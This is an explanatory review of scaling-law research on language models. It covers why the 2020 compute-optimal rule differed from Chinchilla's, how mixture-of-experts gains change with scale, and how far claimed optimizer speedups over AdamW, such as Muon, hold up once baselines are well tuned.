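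Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Under the 2022 rule, a model with 10 million parameters needs about 200 million tokens, so it would reach its ideal stopping point an eighth of the way through the warmup. As a result, small models did badly until they had seen far more text than they should have needed. This made the best number of tokens seem to start high and grow slowly as compute increased, so the best model size seemed to grow fast.

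The fixed batch size caused a similar problem. At about 524,000 tokens per update, the same small model gets fewer than 400 updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one more optimizer setting on the smaller models, then fitted rules for choosing these settings on the larger ones. With those settings they obtained the 2022 exponent without lowering the learning rate during training, so the learning-rate schedule can't explain the difference between the two rules.

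All these faults shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a small part of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and careful tuning matters less. Because the faults mainly affected the smallest models, they changed the slope of the curve, and the extrapolation extended that error to larger models. A fault that affected every run equally would have shifted the whole curve without changing its slope.

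The errors did not show in the curve of loss against compute. Long warmups and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving out the output layer made their compute look too low. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the two errors nearly cancelled, so the faulty method's curve almost matched the corrected one.

Kaplan and colleagues noted in the 2020 paper that their rule allots large models so little text that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss that much text should allow. They estimated that this contradiction arises at about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that their laws must break down by then. Gopher's training budget was already within that range.

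Small runs could have given the right answer. The largest runs in Porian and colleagues' grid used 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, yet their corrected rule predicts Chinchilla's size to within 15% at a budget 23,000 times larger. Fitting the rule on one dataset and tuning the settings took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total, or about $700 at the prices used earlier (probably more in practice, since small runs use chips less efficiently). But they knew which exponent to expect, and a researcher in 2020 could not have known when to stop correcting. They did find that how well the losses extrapolate is one sign that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. With tuned settings, the losses followed a power law that also predicted the loss of a larger run, at 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, while the curves from the untuned experiments extrapolated poorly.

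### What the mistake cost

The compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues give for the switch to the 2022 rule applies to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. They calculated it by assuming that the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is true and comparing the models that the two rules recommend. Their formula gives these values at other budgets:

| Compute under the 2020 rule (FLOPs) | Gain from switching to the 2022 rule |
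|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the two rules recommend similar model sizes, about 270 million and 230 million parameters, so a head-to-head test at that scale would not have shown which was better. They disagree only about how fast model size should grow with compute.

The estimated gain of 3.7 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues left out the factor of two between the minimum compute and the actual compute, which makes the 2020 rule's models larger than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to it. With the smaller models, the same calculation gives 2.2. The loss formula is also uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the constants. With their values, the gain falls further, to about 1.5.

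Nobody followed the 2020 rule exactly, so the excess compute used by real models has to be estimated separately. For DeepMind's Gopher, the original constants imply that a model of the right size for its data could have reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute, and the refitted constants imply half. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier estimated a compute gain of 1.75 times for models of GPT-2's size and 4 times for Google's PaLM. A factor of two to four was a lot of compute to waste on the largest runs of the day, but it is small next to the gain the same studies attribute to the transformer.

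### A forecast that held

OpenAI made a much longer extrapolation for GPT-4 and reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it was highly accurate. The company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to smaller models trained by the same method, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The smaller runs used "at most 10,000x less compute", which presumably means no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of its partial results.

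This was an easier problem than the one Kaplan and colleagues tried to solve. OpenAI had one recipe, which it had deliberately built to behave predictably across sizes, and wanted to forecast its loss at a larger size. Rules for model size are meant to identify the best of many recipes, and a recipe's loss can be predictable even when another recipe would do better. A developer who had trained oversized models at every smaller scale could have forecast the loss of the next oversized model quite well.

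Ranking also needs much finer measurements. By the original formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the two models they compared at 10²¹ FLOPs should differ in loss by about 0.02, or 0.9%. Even a forecast that was accurate to within 1% could therefore put the two models in the wrong order. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss varied by about 0.05 between repeated runs of the same small model, more than twice that difference. They also calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Because loss changes so little near the best size, small errors in measuring it can move the apparent best size a long way. The 2022 rule rests on hundreds of runs, so it is better supported than it would be by any single pair.

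Comparing two recipes that share the same text and tokenizer has one advantage over forecasting the loss of either, because an error in the assumed irreducible loss affects both and partly cancels.

### Predicting loss and predicting ability

Later work suggests that accurate loss forecasts are harder to get than the GPT-4 result implies. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard Chinchilla formula with a newer one on a published collection of training runs. The standard formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a sparser selection of runs, the standard formula's error far outside the range quadrupled, while the newer formula's did not grow. A forecast's reliability may therefore depend largely on which small runs a developer has done and which formula it chooses, and those runs may not show which formula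 is better.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 268 million. Models that small do follow such laws, but only after very extensive tuning, and small errors compound in extrapolation. Lowering the learning rate during each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, the same change had barely moved the best model size. So a training detail can be essential for forecasting loss but make little difference to the choice of model size.

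Lourie and colleagues also found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This probably doesn't contradict Pearce and Song, because formulas based on different counts can all fit the losses well and still imply different best model sizes.

Forecasts of how well a model will do particular tasks, called downstream tasks, are much worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined models and results from two existing projects. Performance improved predictably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks. On the others, scores could fall before they rose, jump suddenly or show no trend. Changing the training text or the text used to measure loss could also change the pattern for a given task. The study covers current practice and only two projects, so better measurements might make more of the tasks predictable. OpenAI claimed only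 to predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

A developer can sometimes compare recipes even when a task score changes irregularly. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. If that holds, a recipe that reaches a given loss with half the compute also reaches the matching abilities with half the compute, however irregularly test scores change with loss. The developer can't predict what the model will be able to do, but can still tell which recipe needs less compute to reach the same abilities. The argument fails if the recipes use different training text, because equal losses then no longer imply equal abilities.

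## Mixture of experts: early small runs predicted a shrinking gain

In 2022, researchers published a scaling law in which the advantage of mixture of experts shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Later studies fitted curves to runs no larger than theirs and found that the advantage grows with model size.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces this network with many, called experts. A router, usually a very small network trained with the rest of the model, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token.

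An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are the ones a single token uses. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so N in the formula 6 × N × D is the active count. In a standard layer, about two thirds of the parameters are in the feed-forward part. Replacing that part with 64 experts of the same size and using one per token makes the layer 43 times larger but adds almost no arithmetic, although the chips still have to store all 64 experts. A model without experts, which uses all its parameters for every token, is called dense.

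### A law with a crossover

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. The models had 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts in every other layer, with one expert per token. They tried three kinds of router and trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They fitted this law:

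log L = a log N + b log X + c (log N)(log X) + d

L is the loss, N is the number of active parameters, and X is the number of experts, adjusted to limit the effect of very large values. The slope of the loss against the number of experts is b + c log N. For the best router, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Experts reduce the loss because b is negative, but they reduce it less in larger models because c is positive. By this law, 64 experts cut the loss by about 13% in the smallest model and 8% in one with 1.3 billion active parameters.

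The slope reaches zero where log N = −b/c. For the best router, this happens at 937 billion active parameters, and beyond that size the law predicts that a dense model would do at least as well. The crossover came at 85 billion for the router trained by reinforcement learning and 83 billion for the one that assigned experts by a fixed rule.

The predicted crossover of 937 billion parameters is over 700 times the size of the largest model in the main set of runs, and it depends heavily on c. Any value of c that rounds to 0.009 puts the crossover between about 230 billion and 5 trillion parameters. Clark and colleagues still recommended experts for every model up to 1.3 billion parameters, and warned that the crossover depended strongly on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with more of them.

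### What the fixed training text did

Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, which is about 8,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 100 for the largest. A model at the predicted crossover would get 0.14 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule is about 20. The predicted crossover therefore applies to a model trained on far less data than any developer would use.

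Each expert also trains on only part of the text. With 512 experts and one expert per token, that part averages about 250 million tokens. Larger models had larger experts, but the average amount of text per expert stayed the same.

A third effect probably matters too. Extra experts act roughly like extra parameters, so they can only reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, that part is about 1.43 for the smallest of these models, 0.32 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.035 at 937 billion. The total loss at the largest size would be about 2.04, so even perfect experts could cut it by less than 2%. The rest comes from the limited amount of training text and the unpredictability of language. If the text had grown with the models, the part due to limited text would have shrunk too.

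Clark and colleagues had some evidence of the problem themselves. When they trained a few of their smallest models on four times as much text, the dense model's loss fell by 0.05 and the loss of the version with 512 experts fell by 0.07. The difference of 0.02 was the smallest they treated as significant, but it suggested that experts help more when training is longer.

### The opposite result

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied training length and expert size in over 100 experiments. Their models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Earlier work had usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into up to 16 smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, so the number of active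 parameters stayed the same. They call the number of pieces the granularity, G.

Their fitted laws, with N now the total number of parameters outside the embeddings, are:

dense: loss = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

MoE: loss = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

With the best model size, amount of training text and granularity for each compute budget, MoE models outperformed dense models at every budget. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, an MoE model matched a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and past 10²⁵ FLOPs that multiple exceeded 40.

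These results rely on long extrapolations. The largest MoE had fewer than 90 million active parameters, so no run took much more than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and 10²⁵ FLOPs is over 100,000 times more compute. Even the figure of 20 requires extrapolating the dense curve to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The growth is also slow, since doubling over five orders of magnitude means growing about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute.

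Of the two changes, the length of training seems to explain more of the disagreement with the earlier law. The fitted constants imply that splitting the experts accounts for only about a factor of two of the 20, so MoE would be far ahead even with full-size experts. Krajewski and colleagues say the earlier crossover happened because MoE models need longer training, so dense models do better once both kinds have far too little text. Their formulas don't reproduce this. With 130 billion tokens, the formulas give an MoE with 64 experts a lower loss than a dense model with the same number of active parameters at every size. The fixed amount of text probably did cause the crossover, but their fit doesn't show how.

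### Two, seven or twenty

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group tested the gain more carefully in *Towards Greater Leverage*, training over 300 models. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and amount of text, separately for MoE and dense models. At 10²² FLOPs, they estimated from their fits that an MoE does best with about 320 billion tokens of text and a dense model with about 180 billion. Giving both the same amount of text, as the 2022 study did, can therefore leave the MoE undertrained.

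They then fitted the compute-equivalent gain itself as a function of compute, granularity and the share of experts active for each token. Their formula gives these values:

| Design | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Gain at 10²² | Gain at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of experts active, each a quarter of the usual size | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.1% active, each a quarter of the usual size | 3.3 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 3.1% active, each 1/24 of the usual size | 4.6 | 7.2 | 18 |

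The runs used to fit the formula went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the last two columns are extrapolations. Tian and colleagues tested one of them by training an MoE close to the design in the bottom row, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the MoE and seven times as much for the dense model. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the MoE averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. At this scale, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to roughly a fifth of the compute, so the test supports a roughly sixfold to eightfold gain. The dense model was ahead early in training, so stopping both runs then would have led to an underestimate of the MoE's gain.

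MoE is hard to set up in very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took their flat gain of 2 from several published comparisons, one of them on image models. That figure is a rough upper bound, and it leaves out newer methods for choosing the number of experts because their accounting stops in 2023. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise their total from 3,360 to about 11,800, within a factor of two of the 22,000 they were trying to explain, but the 7 comes from a 2025 design, which falls outside the period they cover.

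Forethought compares the estimates of 2, 7 and 20 and concludes that the gain grows with compute and is probably larger than 2. The growth seems real, since both scaling studies found it using different methods. The sizes are harder to reconcile, but the table suggests that 2 and 7 can both be correct at 10²² FLOPs, because "mixture of experts" covers designs with very different gains. An estimate of 2 is then fair for a coarse design at that scale, but it is a mistake to assume the gain stays at 2 as compute grows.

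The estimates of 7 and 20 are further apart than they look, because they apply to different compute budgets. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, where Krajewski and colleagues estimate a gain of 20, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives 4.6. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active, but putting that share into the other formula raises the gain only to about 5.5. Much of the remaining gap may arise because they used the same hyperparameters throughout, which would inflate the gain if those settings suited the dense models badly. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

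The two studies also disagree about expert size. Krajewski and colleagues found that smaller experts kept reducing the loss, apart from a few extreme cases, while Tian and colleagues found a best size below which the loss rose again. The two studies define granularity differently, and the later study's preferred value of about 12 equals about 24 on the earlier study's scale. The earlier fit only covered values up to 16, so it may have missed the turning point.

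Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, report that MoE needs about a third as many active parameters for the same results on downstream tasks. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares its new architecture with a strong MoE baseline of the same sparsity, so the comparison doesn't show MoE's gain over dense models.

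### When FLOPs are the wrong budget

All these estimates assume that a FLOP costs the same in an MoE as in a dense model. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) tested this assumption at Amazon. They fitted a scaling law to MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed number of FLOPs, the law always predicted a lower loss when a smaller share of parameters was active, down to 1.5%, the smallest share in the range. A developer who relied on that law would make the model as sparse as possible.

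Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, partly because the chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips. Sarkar and colleagues therefore fixed the hardware and time instead, at four server nodes for five days, and estimated how much useful arithmetic each design could do. The sparsest design was no longer the best, with a predicted loss 0.031 higher than the best design's. In models they trained with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs by loss reversed when they counted hardware time instead of FLOPs.

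Leading open models are only moderately sparse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, of which each token uses 42 billion, or about 5%. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax also build MoE models. The designs of the newest closed frontier models are mostly not public.

The 2022 study went wrong because it trained models of every size on the same amount of text, not because it lacked compute. Training its largest dense model on 130 billion tokens took about 10²¹ FLOPs, five times what the Chinchilla rule calls for at that size, and the smallest models used hundreds of times more text than they needed. Increasing the text along with model size would have taken less compute and been more informative. A fitted trend is valid only for the variables that researchers scaled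 together, so this one applies only to models that grow while their training text stays the same.

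## New optimizers: claimed speedups that shrink, hold or grow

After each batch of training text, a computer calculates the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. A better optimizer lets a model reach the same loss on less text, so the benefit is easy to state as a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer, often claiming a gain of about 2. They disagree about how much of that gain is real and how much remains in larger models.

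### AdamW and Muon

AdamW handles each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter by

learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The division makes step sizes similar for parameters with large and small gradients. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

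Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. Matrices are grids of numbers that convert a layer's input into its output, and they hold most of a transformer's parameters. The averaged gradient of a matrix breaks down into directions of different strengths, and a few are usually far stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to about 1. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the matrix 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves it about equally far along both.

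Exact equalization is slow for large matrices, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial to the matrix several times, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. Developers usually train the embedding table and output layer with AdamW instead. Other matrix-based optimizers, such as Shampoo and SOAP, use more elaborate corrections.

### A weak baseline and a shrinking lead

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, first version September 2025, latest version October 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found that many of the claimed gains came from badly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, including a learning rate that was much too low for small models. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large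 as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

Wen and colleagues trained models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of text (20 tokens per parameter). For each optimizer, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change helped. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the new optimizer's loss.

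No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The fastest were all matrix-based, with speedups of about 1.3 times in models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1 times, no better than that of a minor variant of AdamW, and training with Muon did not improve performance on downstream tasks. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws for AdamW and Muon to 16 runs, and these laws predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

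They also found that loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so a comparison halfway through a run can rank two optimizers wrongly.

By the Chinchilla loss formula, a speedup of 1.1 at this size corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.01. Wen and colleagues retuned a setting for larger models only if no single value had kept the loss within 0.0064 of the best at every smaller size. By that test, AdamW needed four settings retuned and Muon only the learning rate. They then extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones. They describe a full sweep at that size only for AdamW, whose extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. A slightly larger error for Muon would account for much of its lost lead.

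### Settings that have to change with width

In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues replied that, as described earlier, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept their gain of about 1.4 with the right rule for changing the settings with model size. Choosing a large model's settings from those of a small one is called hyperparameter transfer. The paper's rule for the learning rate comes from maximal update parameterization (μP), whose principle is that one update should change a layer's output by the same amount however wide the layer is.

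A layer with n inputs computes each of its outputs as a sum of n products:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. In a hidden layer of width n, each output is a sum of n inputs multiplied by their weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so the n weight changes tend to push the output in the same direction, and together they change it by about η × n. To keep that change constant as the width grows, η has to fall as 1/n. If the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.008 at width 256, μP gives 0.008/16 = 0.0005 at width 4,096.

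With Muon, the learning rate for hidden layers should instead stay the same as the width grows, because Muon's step has a strength of about 1 in every direction and so changes the output by about η at any width. The table shows what happens in a hidden layer when the width grows from 256 to 4,096.

| Rule | Multiplier on the optimizer's step | Resulting change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
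| AdamW, learning rate unchanged | 1 | 16 times as large |
| AdamW, learning rate divided by 16 | 1/16 | the same |
| Muon, learning rate unchanged | 1 | the same |
| Muon, learning rate divided by 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 as large |
| Muon, step matched to AdamW's, learning rate divided by 16 | 1/4 | 1/4 as large |

The last row shows a shortcut used in some large Muon runs. Developers scale up Muon's step until its typical entry is as large as AdamW's, so that they can reuse AdamW's tuned settings. This multiplier grows with the square root of the width, here by a factor of 4, so it only partly offsets the division by 16. Qiu and colleagues call the shortcut incorrect, but *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), a mixture-of-experts paper, still uses it.

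Weight decay causes a similar problem. At each step it shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient, and Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction falls as 1/width. AdamW's coefficient can stay constant because its learning rate already falls as 1/width, but Muon's learning rate stays constant, so its coefficient has to fall instead. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and coefficient as they would for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1x, even though the largest model was only about three times as wide as the smallest.

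That is close to the speedup that Wen and colleagues measured with Muon's decay coefficient fixed. Weight decay probably explains part of the disagreement, but it may not explain all of it, because the studies also used different text and batch sizes.

μP has limits too. Its derivation assumes that the number of training steps stays the same while the width grows, although larger models normally train for longer. Earlier work on AdamW found that μP can set the learning rate too high under those conditions. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a correction if the width changes more than tenfold, which would include the example above. They tuned thoroughly only at 190 million parameters. For the larger models they checked that halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay did not help.

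### Fixing the size of the weights

Kaiyue Wen, the first author of the benchmark that found the shrinking lead, later found a way to recover some of that lead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that normalization makes a transformer largely insensitive to the overall size of a weight matrix. Doubling every number in the matrix has little effect, so training depends on how fast the matrix changes direction. The same update changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one, so weight decay indirectly controls the speed of this change by limiting the matrix's size.

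Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of the matrix and of the update directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, compared with about 1.1 times for ordinary Muon. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports a 1.19-fold gain from adding Hyperball to Muon in a separate series of models, from 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. Multiplying that gain by ordinary Muon's 1.1-fold advantage over AdamW gives about 1.3, which agrees well with the result at 1.2 billion parameters.

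Hyperball may work mainly by correcting the learning rate. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step so that its matrices turned as fast as they do under Hyperball. This reproduced part of Hyperball's usual pattern, a slow start followed by a lead later in training. They concluded that the two optimizers differ mainly in the effective size of their steps, not the direction. If so, a good enough learning-rate schedule could give ordinary Muon much of the same benefit.

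The Hyperball study also includes a larger test, in which models with 8 billion parameters were trained on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, at about the size where the earlier law had predicted that ordinary Muon would do worse than AdamW. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering AdamW's loss by 0.04 would take about 1.8 times the compute, far more than the 1.2 to 1.3 times found in the careful tests. Either the gain grows quickly with size or, more likely, the AdamW run had poor settings.

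### When tuning reverses the trend

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, shows how a tuning error can reverse a trend. The experiment compares two versions of Muon, one with a constant decay coefficient and one whose coefficient falls along with the learning rate. Xin trained all the models, which are mixtures of experts with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters, on a single older chip. The gaps below are in bits per byte of text, a measure of loss.

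| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings | Gap with each version tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the new version appears 1.52 times as efficient at the smallest size. A fuller search of both learning rate and decay reduces that to 1.03, so about 90% of the apparent gain came from uneven tuning. As scale increases, the gain shrinks under shared settings but grows in the tuned comparison.

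The tiny gain is fairly well supported, since the new version did better with all four random seeds at the smallest size. Its growth with model size is not well supported, because it amounts to 0.0015 over three sizes, the two larger sizes have one seed each, and some of the best settings at those sizes lay outside the range Xin tested. Using settings predicted from the two smaller sizes would have made the largest model worse by 0.0014 to 0.0020, about as much as the growth.

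### An optimizer whose gain grows

ADANA is a better candidate for a speedup that grows with scale. With its usual settings, AdamW averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, however long the run. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues argue in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) that the average should cover more steps as training goes on, because useful information in text is spread over ever longer stretches. ADANA averages over about the last eighth of the run so far, so at step 8,000 it covers about 1,000 steps. A damping rule limits the influence of this average, which would otherwise build up noise and make training unstable. ADANA also lowers the weight decay over time.

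In tests on models from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA's gain over a tuned AdamW grew with scale and reached about 1.4. Changing only AdamW's weight decay in the same way gave a gain of about 1.1, so part of the benefit doesn't require a new optimizer. The rest depends heavily on the damping exponent. Exponents of 0.75 and 0.85 gave similar results in small models, but as model size increased, the gain shrank at 0.75 and grew at 0.85, so a developer who chose the exponent using the smallest models could easily have chosen the wrong one.

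Muon's gain shrank on this ladder, but the experiment doesn't suit Muon well. Each update used only 65,536 tokens, and Wen and colleagues expect matrix-based optimizers to do relatively better with larger batches, as do Qiu and colleagues. Ferbach and colleagues also say they did not investigate Muon deeply. In a preliminary test with eight times as many tokens per update, ADANA did so badly in the smallest models that a screen using only those models would have rejected it, but it eventually overtook Muon in larger ones.

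The project used about 22 years of H100 chip time, or roughly $390,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The largest single run took only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which would cost around $1,600 at the efficiency of a frontier run. Most of the money went to finding good settings and trying variants, and the researchers estimate that a full study of batch size could double the expense.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted a scaling law to each optimizer using over 250 runs, on models from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Comparing the exponents could show whether a gain grows with scale, but the fits were unstable. A larger exponent with a larger coefficient gives almost the same curve over the measured range, so removing a single run can change both a lot. The prediction that Muon will lose to AdamW at 7 billion parameters comes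 from separate fits to only 16 runs, so it deserves little weight.

Volkova and colleagues get more stable results by using the same exponents for all optimizers and multiplying the effective model size and amount of text by constants specific to each optimizer. But that formula makes the compute-equivalent gain constant by assumption, so it can't show whether the gain shrinks or grows.

Theory doesn't rule out a speedup that grows with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured a scaling exponent of 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW in a simplified mathematical model. That model trains only its last layer, so it leaves out much of what happens in a language model.

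### A default that suits small models

An optimizer can also contain numerical settings that people rarely think to retune. The usual version of Muon applies its polynomial five times to push each direction's strength towards 1, but very weak directions don't get there in five steps. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, measured these strengths, as fractions of the whole matrix's size, in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers the strengths fell slowly as the models grew, roughly as model size to the power −0.25, but in parts of the last layer the power was as steep as −0.96.

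Magakyan and colleagues extrapolated to a model with 300 billion parameters. In one matrix in the later middle of the network, the median strength would be about 0.0014, and five steps would raise it to about 0.64. In one matrix in the last layer, the median would be about 0.00005, and five steps would raise it only to about 0.025, so at least half of that matrix's directions would contribute almost nothing to the update. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a ten-step version whose published polynomials would bring even the last-layer median close to 1.

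It is unclear how much this failure would reduce Muon's efficiency in a large model. When Magakyan and colleagues kept only the strongest quarter of directions in every matrix of some small models, Muon became 10 to 20% less efficient, and with only a tenth it became about 50% less efficient. In a large model the problem would affect only some late layers, so the reduction would probably be smaller. The measurements also come from dense models, while many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Still, developers can check for the problem in small runs if they record the strengths of the directions as well as the loss. The loss alone would not reveal it, because five steps are enough at those sizes.

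### After fine-tuning

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of text. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested whether Muon's advantage survives this stage. They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters in nearly 600 runs, then did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. They measured how much each pretrained model learned from the new text and how much worse it became on the old.

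Muon always gave lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but with enough pretraining text, the models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning, learning more for the same amount of forgetting. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest. The crossover in total tokens fell much less, from about 9.6 billion to 6 billion. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so if the pattern continued, AdamW would be the better choice for all of them.

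That is a very long extrapolation, and the crossover varied with the fine-tuning dataset. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports the opposite result, with models trained with Muon doing better on downstream tasks in every setting tested. The difference may come from the amount of pretraining or the kind of task. Neither result shows what happens after the long reinforcement learning stage of a frontier model, but pretraining loss alone is clearly not enough to choose an optimizer.

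### What large developers do

Several developers have already switched from AdamW to newer optimizers. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an early exception to AdamW's dominance. It was trained with a version of Muon that includes a safeguard against exploding attention scores. Moonshot had earlier reported that Muon gave a steady twofold speedup in models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues say that work gave AdamW and Muon the same learning rate and weight decay, which may have favoured Muon.

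DeepSeek used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4, citing faster convergence and more stable training. The company kept Muon for the next version but with a separate correction for each attention head, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports works better than ordinary Muon. That version also replaces Adam in the embedding tables and output layer with a method that needs less memory. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model with Muon as its main optimizer, and Xin lists Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as another. Muon and its variants now outnumber AdamW among the top-ranked models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer, according to *On MUON optimization* (2026).

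These models show that Muon can train at very large scale. They are weaker evidence of how much compute it saves, because a developer who trains one production model with Muon doesn't find out how AdamW would have done. The developers presumably ran their own smaller comparisons first, but those would have the same tuning problems as the published ones.

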